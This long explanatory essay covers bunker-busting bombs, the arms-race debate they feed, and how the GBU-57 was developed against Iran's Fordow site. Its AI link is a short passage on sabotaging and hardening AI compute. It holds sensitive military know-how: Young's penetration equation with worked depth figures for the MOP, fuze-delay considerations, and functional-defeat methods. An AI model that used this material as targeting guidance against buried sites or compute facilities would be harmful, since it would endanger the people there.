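# Bunker-busting bombs, deeper burial and the protection of AI compute

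## Buried targets, penetrating bombs and the action-reaction idea

A bunker-busting bomb, or penetrator, is a bomb with a heavy, strong case that enters the ground before it explodes. Air forces want penetrators because governments put the things they most fear losing, such as command posts, missiles, chemical weapons and uranium-enrichment plants, under concrete, soil or rock. American planners call such a site a hard and deeply buried target. The heaviest American conventional penetrator, the 30,000-pound GBU-57 Massive Ordnance Penetrator (MOP), was first used in combat against Iran in June 2025. Iran has deeper tunnels than the ones the MOP hit.

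The sequence of bombs and tunnels looks like an action-reaction cycle, in which each side's military step responds to the other's last one. Strategists have argued since the 1960s over whether arms competitions work that way. The argument now matters for AI compute (the specialised chips that train and run AI models, and the sites that power and cool them) because some strategists expect rival states to threaten those sites.

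### Why states bury things, and what a penetrator does

Burial hides a facility as well as shielding it. Satellites can count the aircraft on a runway, but they show little of a tunnel beyond its entrances and any vents and cables that reach the surface. Buried assets also tend to be the ones an enemy most wants to threaten. Dodge (2021), in *Out of Sight Should Not Mean Out of Reach*, describes how American planners in the Cold War came to doubt that threats to Soviet cities would deter Soviet leaders. They instead targeted what they thought those leaders valued most: their power structure, their means of internal control and their forces for attack abroad. Much of that was in deep shelters. On this reasoning, a bunker can weaken deterrence even if nobody ever attacks it, so Dodge wants the United States to have, in peacetime as well as in war, weapons that can reach bunkers.

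*Effects of Nuclear Earth-Penetrator and Other Weapons* (2005), a National Research Council report from the US National Academies, gives the standard classification, which is based on the position of the roof over the working space. An aboveground hardened structure has its roof above ground level, even if banks of earth cover its sides. A shallow underground structure has its roof between the surface and 20 metres down. A deep underground structure has at least 20 metres of soil or rock, which engineers call overburden, above its roof. The phrase "hard and deeply buried" therefore includes some aboveground structures, such as a thick-walled bunker in a desert.

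Many of the shallow sites are "cut and cover", meaning that builders dig a pit, put up a concrete box and fill the earth back in. The more elaborate ones have layers of protection, such as a command bunker that the National Research Council describes, which has a two-metre concrete roof under three metres of packed soil, a metre of reinforced concrete, three metres of crushed rock, another metre of concrete and three more metres of soil. Deep sites rely mostly on the mountain above them for protection. Many underground command complexes and missile tunnels lie between 100 and 400 metres down, most at less than 250 metres, and a few reach 500 to 700 metres in sound granite or limestone. By 2005 the US Defense Intelligence Agency had identified about 10,000 hard and deeply buried targets of all classes on the territory of potential adversaries. About a fifth had a major strategic function,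 and over half of those were in or near cities.

An ordinary bomb is a fairly thin steel shell around a large charge. It usually explodes at the surface, where most of its force goes into the air. A penetrator has a thicker steel case and less explosive. *Defeating Hard and Deeply Buried Targets in 2035* (Hart, 2012), a paper for the US Air War College, gives figures for the BLU-109, a common American penetrator in the 2,000-pound class. The bomb has a forged steel case an inch thick, 550 pounds of explosive, and a tail fuze that delays the explosion until it has broken in. It can pass through up to six feet of reinforced concrete. A general-purpose bomb of the same weight carries roughly 1.7 times as much explosive but would break up or explode on hitting the same concrete.

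The fuze delay matters as much as the case. A charge that explodes inside a room fills it with blast, and one that explodes in the ground short of the room still sends far more of its energy through soil and rock than a surface burst would. According to the National Research Council, as quoted by Dodge, exploding a nuclear weapon a few metres below the surface cuts the yield needed to destroy a buried target by a factor of 15 to 25. But the fuze has to survive the impact, and Hart reports that some BLU-109s exploded early or not at all against targets with improved hardening.

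People and machines underground need air, electricity, cooling and a connection to the outside, so an attacker can also stop a buried site from working without destroying its rooms. This approach, called functional defeat, means cutting off the site's entrances, power, air or communications. Hart recounts that Pentagon planners in 2000 played the term down because it kept attention on the facility itself. They preferred "full-dimensional" defeat, which also covers the outside networks the facility depends on.

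Attacking a buried site's entrances and utilities is appealing because 300 metres of granite do not protect a power line that runs across open country. But deep sites typically have duplicate ventilation, power and communications, and a crew with machinery can reopen a blocked entrance. The attacker may also struggle to tell whether the site has stopped working, and for how long.

### Rounds before the MOP

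The best-known penetrators of the Second World War were British. The engineer Barnes Wallis designed the 12,000-pound Tallboy, which the Royal Air Force first dropped in June 1944, and the 22,000-pound Grand Slam, first dropped in March 1945. Their targets included the concrete shelters that Germany had built for submarines and rockets. On 27 March 1945 two Grand Slams broke through the roof of the unfinished Valentin submarine factory near Bremen, where the concrete was about 4.5 metres thick. The outcome at Wizernes in northern France was closer to functional defeat, as Tallboys left the concrete dome over a V-2 rocket base standing but wrecked the hillside around it, and the Germans abandoned the site. By then Germany had moved its main V-2 production into tunnels near Nordhausen, after British bombers struck the rocket centre at Peenemünde in August 1943.

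The next hurried effort came during the 1991 Gulf War, when American planners judged that the BLU-109 could not defeat some of Iraq's multi-layered underground bunkers. Within weeks, engineers produced the GBU-28, a laser-guided, 5,000-pound-class bomb, making the first cases from surplus artillery barrels. In tests, according to Hart, it went through well over 100 feet of earth or 20 feet of solid concrete. Aircraft dropped two before the war ended. The main evidence of damage was sensor footage of smoke coming from an entrance just after one of the strikes.

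That war also showed every government what guided bombs could do to buildings on the surface. Hart ranks deep burial among the easier counters to American precision weapons because tunnel-boring machines and high-strength concrete had improved so much. Dodge writes that better conventional munitions drove Iran and China, among others, to build deeper and harder bunkers. *Bunker Busters* (Park, 2026) gave the same account in October 2026, describing penetrators as a once-niche weapon that had become mainstream because adversaries had responded to precision attack by hardening and burying their facilities. The account is plausible, but all three writers are describing other governments' motives from the American side.

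### The action-reaction idea and its critics

Robert McNamara, US Secretary of Defense under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, gave the classic statement of the action-reaction idea in a speech to editors and publishers in San Francisco on 18 September 1967. He said that a build-up of offensive or defensive weapons by either superpower, or even a realistic prospect of one, would "necessarily trigger reactions on the other side", whatever the two sides intended. *Action, Reaction* (2014), by the arms-control analyst Michael Krepon on Arms Control Wonk, reprints the central passage.

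McNamara's example was missile defence, which poses a problem similar to that of bunkers. In the passage that accompanies the U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967), he predicted that if the United States built a heavy defence against ballistic missiles, the Soviet Union would enlarge its offensive forces enough to cancel the advantage. According to a *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, Soviet planners "would be forced to react", and the defence would neither further reduce the risk of attack nor meaningfully reduce the damage from one.

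Uncertainty drives the cycle in this account. Neither side knows what the other will have in five or ten years, so each plans against more than it expects. McNamara (1967), in the *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech*, told the same audience that security depended on assuming a "worst plausible case". In December 1962, he had advised Kennedy to double the estimated requirement for strategic forces. George Rathjens, an MIT scientist who had served on defence advisory panels, warned in *The Dynamics of the Arms Race* (1969) that recent American and Soviet decisions might leave both countries less secure. He thought nobody could curb the race without first reducing each side's uncertainty about the other's intentions and capabilities.

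McNamara's speech made the action-reaction idea famous, but it also announced a missile defence whose origins were partly domestic. McNamara explained why such a defence would provoke a response, then presented a light system anyway, which he said was for use against China. Krepon refers readers to a study of bureaucratic and domestic politics in the Johnson administration to explain the decision.

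Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist who had made his name at the RAND Corporation, built a much larger case along these lines. In his 1976 essay *Racing Forward? Or Ambling Back?* (reprinted in *Nuclear Heuristics*, Zarate and Sokolski 2009), he tested two claims that the theory seemed to require. One was that American officials habitually overestimated Soviet forces. They had done so in the "missile gap" scare around 1960, but Wohlstetter found that from the early 1960s their forecasts of Soviet missile deployment were too low, and for some years got worse. The midpoint of the official 1964 forecast for 1967 was 120 silos too low.

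The other requirement was that American strategic spending should be rising. In constant 1976 dollars, it fell from $32.6 billion in fiscal 1952 to $7.7 billion in fiscal 1976. Wohlstetter argued that a country whose budget had shrunk by three quarters was not in an arms race. The military historian Michael Howard later summed up the lesson by saying that Soviet weapons policy followed the Soviets' "own very different agenda". His conclusion goes a step beyond the essay's figures, which show that the predicted spiral did not occur but give less evidence of what Soviet planners were doing instead.

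Better evidence on the Soviet side comes from a 1995 study for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, quoted in *The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities* (Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne, 2021). The study found that the Soviets did respond to qualitative advances in American technology, but that the number of weapons they built had more to do with a vast defence industry that needed steady production. Harold Brown, President Carter's Secretary of Defense, had said much the same of Soviet spending in 1979: "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build."

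Trachtenberg and colleagues write in defence of American nuclear modernisation, and many of the former officials they interviewed had run the programmes in question. Yet they accept that the two sides influenced each other, while rejecting the idea of an American-led spiral that American restraint would have stopped. The Pentagon's own history of the competition, finished in 1981, also took a position between the two camps and found "complex patterns of mutual influence". Krepon, who has more sympathy for McNamara's view, thinks the action-reaction pattern was strongest at particular moments, such as the years around 1970, when multiple-warhead missiles and missile defences were maturing together.

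The critics' evidence is strongest against a general spiral in budgets and warhead totals, and weaker against a narrow claim about one weapon and one kind of target. Nuclear missiles have many possible purposes, so a government may want more of them for reasons unrelated to its rival's latest purchase, whereas a penetrator has hardly any purpose except to reach hardened or buried targets. The 1995 finding also supports the narrow claim, because a deeper bunker or a stronger bomb is a qualitative change, the kind to which the Soviets did respond.

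### Three tests for a real cycle

Wohlstetter complained that action-reaction language was "vague enough to rationalize events after the fact". Almost any bomb or bunker can be called a reaction, because it comes after some example of the other. Three tests drawn from this dispute make such a claim harder to support.

The first is that the response has to come after the stimulus. McNamara allowed for reactions to a mere prospect, so the stimulus dates from when a government could have learned of its rival's programme, which may be years before the weapon exists. The Tallboy fits poorly, because Wallis was already proposing a ten-ton, deep-penetrating bomb in 1941, when work on the German submarine pens in France had barely begun, and he had dams and mines in mind as well as fortifications.

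Next, the people who made the decision should cite the stimulus as a reason for it. The best evidence is a record of their private reasoning. Public statements are weaker, because officials use claims about threats to win budget arguments. Wohlstetter, for example, describes McNamara bringing up the embarrassment of the missile gap again in 1964 to hold down requests from the armed services. An opposing country's analysis of what the decision-makers must have been thinking is weaker still.

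The last test is whether another cause also explains the step. Matthew Kroenig's *Arms Racing Under Nuclear Tripolarity* (Atlantic Council, 2022) shows that this test can rule out even a large apparent reaction. The United States is replacing its missiles, submarines and bombers while Russia and China modernise theirs, but the American systems were nearing the end of their service lives, so any government that wanted to keep nuclear weapons would have had to replace them. Kroenig adds that states often decline to match a rival because their strategy does not call for parity, they lack the money, or their own institutions get in the way. China, for instance, kept a small deterrent for decades while both superpowers built far larger ones.

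The GBU-28 passes all three tests. It followed the discovery of bunkers that existing bombs could not reach, its makers said they built it to hit those bunkers, and nothing else explains why they built it so quickly.

The spread of tunnelling after 1991 is harder to attribute to precision bombing. The Soviet Union, North Korea and China had built underground on a large scale during the Cold War, well before precision bombing had proved itself, so some of the later digging continued an existing practice. Better boring machines and the desire for concealment could also explain it. The number of known strategic sites was rising by about 10 per cent a year in 2005, but the National Research Council attributed most of that increase to American intelligence finding existing sites and a smaller part to new construction.

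Dodge's paper shows how easily the standard for what counts as an arms race can shift. She credits precision weapons with driving Iran and China to dig deeper, but argues that a new American nuclear penetrator could not start an arms race, partly because Russia already had such work under way and partly because other countries treat American programmes as one factor among many. Both claims can be true only if digging deeper does not count as racing.

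### MAIM

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, brought AI compute into this history by proposing the idea of mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, in which rivals deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. The name plays on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine of nuclear deterrence through certain retaliation, but here the threat is to the AI project itself. The sabotage could range from cyberattacks to physical strikes on a frontier cluster, a computing site large enough to train the most capable AI models of its time. A government that believed such a threat would have a reason to harden the cluster, disperse it or put it underground, and its rival would then have a reason to look for ways to overcome those protections.

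## How deep a penetrating bomb can reach in soil, concrete and rock

A penetrator uses its speed to get into the ground and its explosive to do the damage. A 13,600-kilogram MOP travelling at 305 metres per second has about 630 megajoules of kinetic energy, roughly what 150 kilograms of TNT releases. That energy goes into crushing the ground ahead of the bomb and pushing it aside. *Bunker Buster* (2025), a graphic from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, puts the explosive charge at roughly 5,000 pounds (2,300 kilograms), which releases many times more energy than the impact.

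General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave the usual public figure for the MOP's speed in a briefing transcribed in the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Gen. Dan Caine credits members* (2025). He said that the bombs moved down a shaft at Fordow, an Iranian enrichment plant, at more than 1,000 feet (305 metres) per second. The National Research Council used 500 metres per second for a heavy penetrator dropped from high altitude. A body that fell 13 kilometres without air resistance would land at about that speed, so a bomb would need a rocket motor to go much faster.

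### Young's equation

Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, began a programme of penetration tests in 1960 because it wanted to design a nuclear penetrator. C. W. Young fitted an equation to the results, and Sandia published it in 1967. The equation is empirical, meaning that it summarises what test projectiles did and does not follow from the physics of rock. Young (1997), in *Penetration Equations*, revised it to cover soil, rock and concrete with a single formula. In metric units, for impacts at 61 metres per second or more, it is:

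*D* = 0.000018 × *S* × *N* × (*m*/*A*)^0.7 × (*V* − 30.5)

- *D* is the distance the bomb travels through the ground, in metres. A bomb that enters at a slant ends up less deep than this.
- *S* is the ground index, which Young calls the S-number. Softer ground has a higher index, and doubling the index doubles the distance.
- *N* describes the nose. It is 0.56 for a flat nose and about 1.0 to 1.1 for a long, slender one.
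- *m* is the bomb's mass in kilograms and *A* its cross-sectional area in square metres, so *m*/*A* is the mass behind each square metre of the bomb's front.
- *V* is the speed at impact, in metres per second.

The constant is converted directly from the 0.00178 in Young's original version, which uses feet, pounds and inches. The National Research Council used 0.0000175, which gives depths about 3 per cent smaller. Repeated tests in similar ground differ from the equation by about 10 per cent, so the choice of constant hardly matters.

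The ground index matters far more. In Young's tables, dense cemented sand has an index of 2 to 4, stiff silt and clay 5 to 10, and wetter clay 10 to 20. Concrete has a default value of 0.9. For rock, Young calculates the index from two properties:

*S* = 2.7 × (*f* × *Q*)^−0.3

Here *f* is the compressive strength of an intact sample in megapascals, and *Q* is a score between 0.1 and 1.0 for how free the rock is of cracks and weathering. Because the exponent is small, doubling the rock's strength reduces the depth by only 19 per cent. Cracks can matter more, since a bomb would go about 57 per cent deeper into highly fractured rock (*Q* = 0.2) than into a massive formation of the same stone (*Q* = 0.9). Engineers have to judge *Q* from descriptions of the site, and Young warns that the index for rock can be wrong by 20 per cent with very good data and by as much as 100 per cent when *Q* is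 little more than a guess.

### One bomb, two very different depths

The MOP is about 0.8 metres across, so its cross-section is 0.50 square metres and its mass per square metre of cross-section is about 27,000 kilograms. Raised to the power 0.7, that is about 1,270. At 305 metres per second, the speed term is 274.5. The equation then gives 6.3 metres for each unit of the ground index with a nose value of 1.0, or 6.9 metres with a more slender nose at 1.1. With the more slender nose, the bomb travels about 7 metres through ground with an index of 1 and about 70 metres through ground with an index of 10.

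An index of 1 is typical of moderately soft concrete or middling rock. Strong, unbroken granite has an index closer to 0.6, and a MOP at this speed would penetrate it to about 4 metres. The table gives depths for other kinds of ground, calculated with a nose value of 1.0.

| Ground | Index | Depth at 305 m/s | Depth at 500 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-strength rock | 0.76 | 5 m | 8 m |
| Moderately soft concrete | 1.0 | 6 m | 11 m |
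| Low-strength rock | 1.3 | 8 m | 14 m |
| Silty clay | 8 | 50 m | 86 m |
| Moist clay | 10 | 63 m | 107 m |

These differences explain why published figures for the MOP seem to contradict each other. FDD reports that it can penetrate "at least 200 feet", or 61 metres, without specifying the type of ground. Scientific American's *Ancient geology could insulate Iran's nuclear centrifuges from bombing* gives a few hundred feet in soft earth and clay, but probably only a few dozen feet in harder rock. At 305 metres per second, the equation gives 61 metres in clay with an index just under 10. At 500 metres per second, the bomb could go that far in gravel or sand. To penetrate 61 metres of rock with an index of 1, it would have to hit at about 2,700 metres per second, more than twice the highest speed for which Young considers the equation valid.

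After the June 2025 strikes, the science journalist Geoff Brumfiel did a similar calculation for NPR's *Why America's giant bunker-busting bombs may have failed to reach their target*. He got 7.9 metres in medium-strength rock and up to 80 metres in silty clay. His rock figure corresponds to an impact at 500 metres per second. At the speed Caine mentioned, the depth in the same rock would be less than 5 metres.

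The quoted figures for concrete are harder to reconcile. *Nuclear Bunker Busters*, a newsletter article by Schiff, quotes 18 metres for concrete with a strength of 34 megapascals and 2.4 metres for concrete about twice as strong. Using a different penetration equation, Schiff concludes that the two figures cannot both be right and that the 200-foot figure must refer to soil. Young's formula for concrete supports both conclusions. It predicts that an MOP striking at 305 metres per second would penetrate roughly 5 metres of the weaker concrete and 4 metres of the stronger. Doubling the concrete's strength should therefore reduce the depth by about a fifth, whereas the quoted figures imply a reduction of almost seven-eighths.

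### Why heavier and faster bombs gain so little

How deep a bomb penetrates depends on its mass per square metre of frontal area. Doubling the mass while keeping the proportions also widens the bomb, so the mass per square metre rises by only 26 per cent and the depth by 18 per cent. To go twice as deep at the same speed, the MOP would have to weigh about 20 times as much, or some 265 tonnes.

The exact gain in depth from extra mass is uncertain. Before 1997 Young used a power of 0.5 for soil and rock and 1.0 for concrete. He then settled on 0.7 because it fitted all the tests adequately. With the older values, doubling the mass would add 12 per cent to the depth in rock and 26 per cent in concrete.

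A slim bomb can penetrate nearly as deep as a much heavier one. The National Research Council calculated that a penetrator weighing 2,668 kilograms and measuring 0.37 metres across would reach 7.5 metres into medium-strength rock at 500 metres per second. The MOP weighs five times as much and would reach about 8 metres at that speed, though it can carry a charge almost as heavy as the entire slimmer bomb. Designers could make a MOP longer without making it wider, but a longer case bends more easily when the ground pushes on it from the side, and the bomb has to fit inside an aircraft. The Council recommended a length of eight to ten times the diameter.

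Increasing the speed looks more promising, because the equation gives slightly more than twice the depth for twice the speed, if the bomb stays intact as the equation assumes. A MOP that stops from 305 metres per second within 6.3 metres undergoes an average deceleration of about 750 times gravity, with a peak about 50% higher. In clay, the average would be about 75 times gravity. At 1,000 metres per second, pushing rock aside would alone put about 1.3 gigapascals of pressure on the nose, which is close to the strength of very hard steel.

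The maximum impact speed a penetrator can survive is lower in harder ground. The National Research Council considered a nuclear penetrator whose parts could survive a peak deceleration of 10,000 times gravity. That limit allowed an impact speed of about 1,200 metres per second in low-strength rock and 700 in medium-strength rock. In silty clay, the committee capped the speed at 1,500 metres per second because nobody had tested a penetrator much above that.

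Even an unbreakable bomb could reach only a limited depth. *Los Alamos Scientist's Insights On The GBU-57 Massive Ordnance Penetrator*, published by the defence news site The War Zone, is an interview with Gary Stradling, who worked on high-speed impacts at Los Alamos National Laboratory and later at the Defense Threat Reduction Agency. He said that a solid tungsten rod three feet thick and 30 feet long would stop at a certain depth even if it hit the ground at unlimited speed. At extreme speeds metal and rock both flow like liquids, and the rod wears away as it advances. By the standard theory of such impacts, the rod would penetrate about 80 feet of granite, and because it is solid it would have no room for explosive.

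### Uneven ground and the choice of moment

Few sites are as uniform as these calculations assume. The National Research Council reported that massive rock with few cracks is rare, and that test penetrators had gone up to 50 per cent deeper into rock than predicted. Cracks let a bomb go deeper on average, but they can also turn it off course or break it. To keep the bomb from breaking, the Council's committee proposed making the case in one piece from the toughest high-strength steel available. Raymond Jeanloz, a Berkeley geophysicist who served on the committee, told NPR that fractures and gaps can also disperse a bomb's blast.

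Bunker builders can make the ground uneven by alternating concrete slabs with soil or broken rock. Young's method treats such a target one layer at a time. The engineer calculates how far the bomb would go if the layer were infinitely thick and, if the actual layer is thinner than that distance, calculates the bomb's exit speed. A layer of fill half as thick as that distance takes half the bomb's energy, so the bomb exits at 71 per cent of the speed at which it entered. The bomb's nose also takes a new impact at each hard slab, which could make the case or the fuze fail.

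The fuze has to set off the charge at the right point in the bomb's path through the ground. In the worked example, the bomb comes to rest in about 0.04 seconds in rock and about 0.4 seconds in clay. Caine explained in the transcript from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency that a longer delay lets the bomb drive deeper before it explodes, and that each MOP dropped on Fordow had its own setting. To set a fixed delay correctly, planners have to know the ground and the depth of the room. The bomb explodes in the rock above if the delay is too short, and may pass through the room and explode under the floor if it is too long.

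A smart fuze reduces that dependence. These fuzes generally measure deceleration, which almost disappears when the bomb passes from rock or concrete into air, so they can detect a room or count floors. *Massive Ordnance Penetrator (MOP) Modification*, from the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), describes the Large Penetrator Smart Fuze as a way to lower the risk from uncertain intelligence about a target.

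An attacker can also drop a second bomb on the same point. Young gives rock rubble an index of 2 to 4, so the second bomb passes through rock broken by the first far more easily than through intact rock. But the rubble still slows it, so it reaches the intact rock beneath at a lower speed than the first bomb did. Each later bomb has more rubble to cross and so adds less depth. The bombs also have to hit almost the same spot, and each must avoid the blast of the one before. Stradling told TWZ that his colleagues called this idea "sequential miracles" and were both optimistic and sceptical about it.

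### The explosion and the shock beyond it

If the bomb explodes inside a tunnel or room, the walls confine the blast and channel it along the passages. If it explodes in the rock above, only a shock wave reaches the room. The shock weakens quickly as it spreads over a larger area and loses energy to crushing and cracking the rock. Joints and changes of rock type also scatter it. As a rule, the distance at which an explosion does a given amount of damage grows with the cube root of its energy, so doubling the distance takes eight times as much explosive.

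A conventional penetrator has to get close to its target. The National Research Council judged that conventional weapons were unlikely to be effective against a target the penetrator could not reach. Scaling its nuclear calculations down to a charge of about two tonnes suggests that the MOP could collapse a tunnel about 10 metres away in granite. The estimate is crude, but even twice that distance is far less than the nearly 90 metres of rock that NPR reports above Fordow. American planners sent their bombs down the site's ventilation shafts.

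### The 2005 study of nuclear penetrators

A nuclear weapon releases enough energy to destroy a tunnel hundreds of metres away. In the early 2000s the Bush administration studied a Robust Nuclear Earth Penetrator, which would have put an existing nuclear bomb into a stronger case. Congress asked for an independent study of the health and environmental effects of such weapons, which the National Research Council published in 2005.

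The committee heard public and classified briefings, and had the Defense Threat Reduction Agency and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory run computer models of attacks on three imaginary sites: a command post three kilometres from the centre of a city of about 3 million people, a chemical weapons plant 60 kilometres from the nearest city, and a nuclear weapons store 20 kilometres from a small town. The models covered penetrators with yields from one kiloton to one megaton, people outdoors and indoors, and a year's range of winds.

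The National Research Council found that a nuclear penetrator gets most of its advantage over a surface explosion from the first three metres of depth. It calculated that a shock strong enough to wreck a typical tunnel in granite would reach 125 metres if a 300-kiloton weapon exploded on the surface, and 389 metres if the same weapon exploded three metres down. A surface explosion would need a yield of about six megatons to match the buried one.

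Those distances assume a direct hit and give only an even chance of destroying the tunnel. For a high probability of destruction, the committee put the limit at about 200 metres for a 300-kiloton penetrator and 300 metres for a one-megaton penetrator. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Earth-Penetrating Weapons* gives a similar figure, about 1,000 feet (300 metres), for a penetrator with the 1.2-megaton B83 warhead. The deepest known bunkers, at 500 to 700 metres, are below all of these limits.

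Penetrating deeper would add some shock, but it would also make the weapon more likely to break before it exploded. Gsponer (2005), in *The B61-based "Robust Nuclear Earth Penetrator"*, estimates that the existing American nuclear penetrator, the B61-11, reaches three to six metres in reinforced concrete or solid rock, and calls extending that to between 15 and 30 metres a considerable technical challenge.

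No penetrator can carry a nuclear warhead deep enough to keep the radioactivity underground. To contain a 300-kiloton explosion, engineers would have to place the device about 800 metres down and carefully refill the hole. In rock, a penetrator stops within metres of the surface and leaves an open hole behind it. The explosion therefore throws up radioactive soil and rock, and the National Research Council found that it would cause practically as many casualties as a surface explosion of the same yield.

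A penetrator reduces casualties only because a smaller weapon can do the same damage underground. To illustrate this, the committee compared the effects on Washington of a 10-kiloton penetrator and a 250-kiloton surface explosion, which would produce the same shock 70 metres down. With everyone outdoors, the modelled casualties were about 100,000 deaths and serious injuries for the penetrator and 800,000 for the surface explosion. Fallout caused about three-quarters of the penetrator's casualties. In remote areas, the smaller weapon reduced casualties by a factor of 10 to 100.

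Wind could change these totals greatly. If a 300-kiloton penetrator were used against the command post near the large city, acute radiation from fallout would kill an estimated 90,000 to 800,000 people, depending on the wind's direction. Across all the cases, estimated casualties ranged from hundreds to more than a million.

The models rest on limited evidence in places. The data on tunnels come from eight underground nuclear tests, only two of which were mainly meant to test structures in granite. The fallout estimates are even less certain, because the United States had carried out only three nuclear tests at comparably shallow depths, none of them in rock. The committee put the overall uncertainty in casualties at about a factor of ten. It also assumed that the attacker knew exactly where the target was and that the weapon arrived, survived the impact and exploded. Real attacks would therefore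 succeed less often than the calculated depths suggest.

The committee gave conventional weapons less attention because it ran short of time and resources, and it wrote before the MOP existed. Its view that many important bunkers were beyond the reach of conventional penetrators is still consistent with Young's equation, which predicts that even the MOP would penetrate only a few metres of strong rock. The government eventually abandoned the nuclear project. Jeanloz told NPR that a major lesson of the study was that digging deeper is cheaper and easier than penetrating to the extra depth.

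### What remains classified

The equations are public, but many of the measurements that would settle arguments about particular weapons are secret. The National Research Council produced a classified annex, which it said did not change its conclusions. The depth of soil that the B61-11 must be able to penetrate is also secret. For the MOP, DOT&E assessed the version now in service in a classified 2017 report, and in August 2024 it sent the Secretary of Defense a classified update on the bomb's integration with the B-2. A senior defence official quoted in TWZ's *GBU-57 Massive Ordnance Penetrator's Results From Iran Strike Will Inform Its Future* refused to discuss the bomb's capabilities beyond what was already public.

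Stradling told TWZ that around 2012 he stood beside the hole a MOP had made in a mountain at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. The hole led down to a chamber that engineers had mined in hard rock. He did not say how deep the chamber was.

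## Building the GBU-57 for Fordow, 2002 to 2025

The Air Force was considering a bomb of the MOP's weight in 2002, and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA), the Pentagon agency for countering weapons of mass destruction, set off a MOP inside a test tunnel in 2007. In his June 2025 briefing, however, General Caine traced the bomb's origin to Fordow. He said a DTRA officer first learned about the site in 2009, and that the officer and a colleague realised the United States had no weapon able to destroy it, so they worked with industry to develop the GBU-57. His account fits only the bomb's later development.

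### The bomb before Fordow

The 2002 concept was nicknamed "Big BLU", from the military abbreviation for "bomb, live unit". Northrop Grumman and Lockheed Martin worked on it until funding and technical problems ended the effort. Interest returned after the 2003 invasion of Iraq, where existing penetrators did not go deep enough or do enough damage, according to the *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles*. DTRA started the MOP project in response, with Boeing as the builder. The U.S. Air Force fact sheet *Massive Ordnance Penetrator* (2015) dates the first tests to 2004 and describes the bomb as the answer to a "long-standing requirement".

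In 2006 DTRA's own director, James Tegnelia, said it was "a lot easier to dig a tunnel 50 feet deeper" than to develop a weapon that could defeat 60 feet of granite, according to *Brace for a Big, Big Boom* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. DTRA was then planning to set off a 700-ton charge in Nevada to learn what a very large conventional explosion would do to tunnels in granite. It later cancelled that test but continued work on the GBU-57.

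The MOP's first explosive test took place at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico on 14 March 2007, according to DefenceTalk's *Massive Ordnance Penetrator Successfully Completes Static Lethality Test*. Engineers detonated the bomb in a tunnel, so the test measured the explosion's effect on a tunnel but not the bomb's ability to reach one. At that stage the Defense Threat Reduction Agency had a $30 million technology programme and no commitment to buy anything. Its *First Massive Ordnance Penetrator Explosive Test Successful* (2007) describes the goal as demonstrating technologies for a possible later purchase.

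Seven months later, in October 2007, the Pentagon asked Congress for nearly $88 million as part of a much larger request for the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, citing an "urgent operational need". Most of the money was for finishing the bomb, and $4.2 million for modifying B-2 stealth bombers to carry it. A senior defence official mentioned buried targets in Afghanistan, but outside experts quoted in Agence France-Presse's *Pentagon seeks urgent funding for massive bunker busting bomb* (2007) thought the likely target was Iran. One of them, John Pike of GlobalSecurity.org, said that American interest in the bomb began around the time Iran was piling earth over its enrichment plant at Natanz.

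Natanz plausibly influenced the early project. An opposition group had exposed the plant in 2002, two years before the first MOP tests. But Pike noted only that the timing coincided, and the Iraqi bunkers are enough to explain why the project began.

A B-52 made the first test drop of the Massive Ordnance Penetrator in 2008. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Big Bang?*, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency ended its demonstration in January 2010 after five drops from B-52s, and the Air Force took over the next month. It ran the bomb as a "quick reaction capability", a type of programme that skips many of the usual steps in buying a weapon.

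### How Iran built Fordow

Fordow lies inside a mountain about 20 kilometres north of Qom, on the grounds of a Revolutionary Guard base. Five tunnels lead in, and Gulf News' *Inside Iran's Fordow nuclear site* puts the enrichment halls at an estimated 80 to 90 metres below ground. When inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) first visited in October 2009, they found space for about 3,000 centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. Iran had installed pipes, cables and mounting pads, but no centrifuges.

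The inspectors also asked when and why Iran had started building. Commercial satellite images showed construction at the site between 2002 and 2004, and again from 2006. In a letter quoted in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council* (2009), Iran said growing threats of military attack had led it to build "contingency centers" for various organisations. Natanz was among the threatened sites, so Iran's atomic energy organisation asked for one as a backup, and received Fordow in the second half of 2007. Other governments told the IAEA that design work on the enrichment plant had begun in 2006.

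Albright, Pabian and Stricker conclude in *The Fordow Enrichment Plant, aka Al Ghadir* that construction at Fordow began as early as 2002. They rely on documents that Israel seized from Iran's nuclear archive in 2018. Under the code name Al Ghadir, Iran was building a plant to make weapon-grade uranium for a programme that aimed at five nuclear warheads. If they are right, Iran had chosen the mountain for enrichment years before the date it gave the IAEA, and secrecy mattered at least as much as protection. American officials also stressed secrecy in 2009. Inspectors were already at Natanz and would have noticed if Iran had made weapon-grade uranium there.

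### Fifteen years of studying one mountain

American intelligence agencies had found Fordow well before 2009. They began looking for a second enrichment plant after Natanz was exposed, and their satellites picked up the digging near Qom, according to Fox News' *U.S. Officials Found Clues Revealing Iran Nuclear Site*. An official in the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009) said the government had been watching the construction for several years. The agencies took longer to establish the site's purpose. *Public Points for Qom Disclosure*, the talking points American officials prepared for the public disclosure in September 2009, dates the information that increased their confidence to "earlier this year", the same year DTRA's officer received the file.

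In the transcript published by the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, Caine said the officer and his colleague studied the geology and watched the Iranians dig. They noted the weather, the material that came out of the tunnels, and the origin of the building materials that went in. They also examined the ventilation and exhaust shafts, the electrical and environmental control systems, and each piece of equipment that entered or left.

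Much of this information helps planners calculate how deep a bomb will go. Excavated rock can show what the mountain is made of and how badly it is cracked, and Young's equation depends on both. Construction records help planners work out the depth and shape of the rooms, which they need to set a fuze delay. The electrical and ventilation systems show which parts are essential to running a plant.

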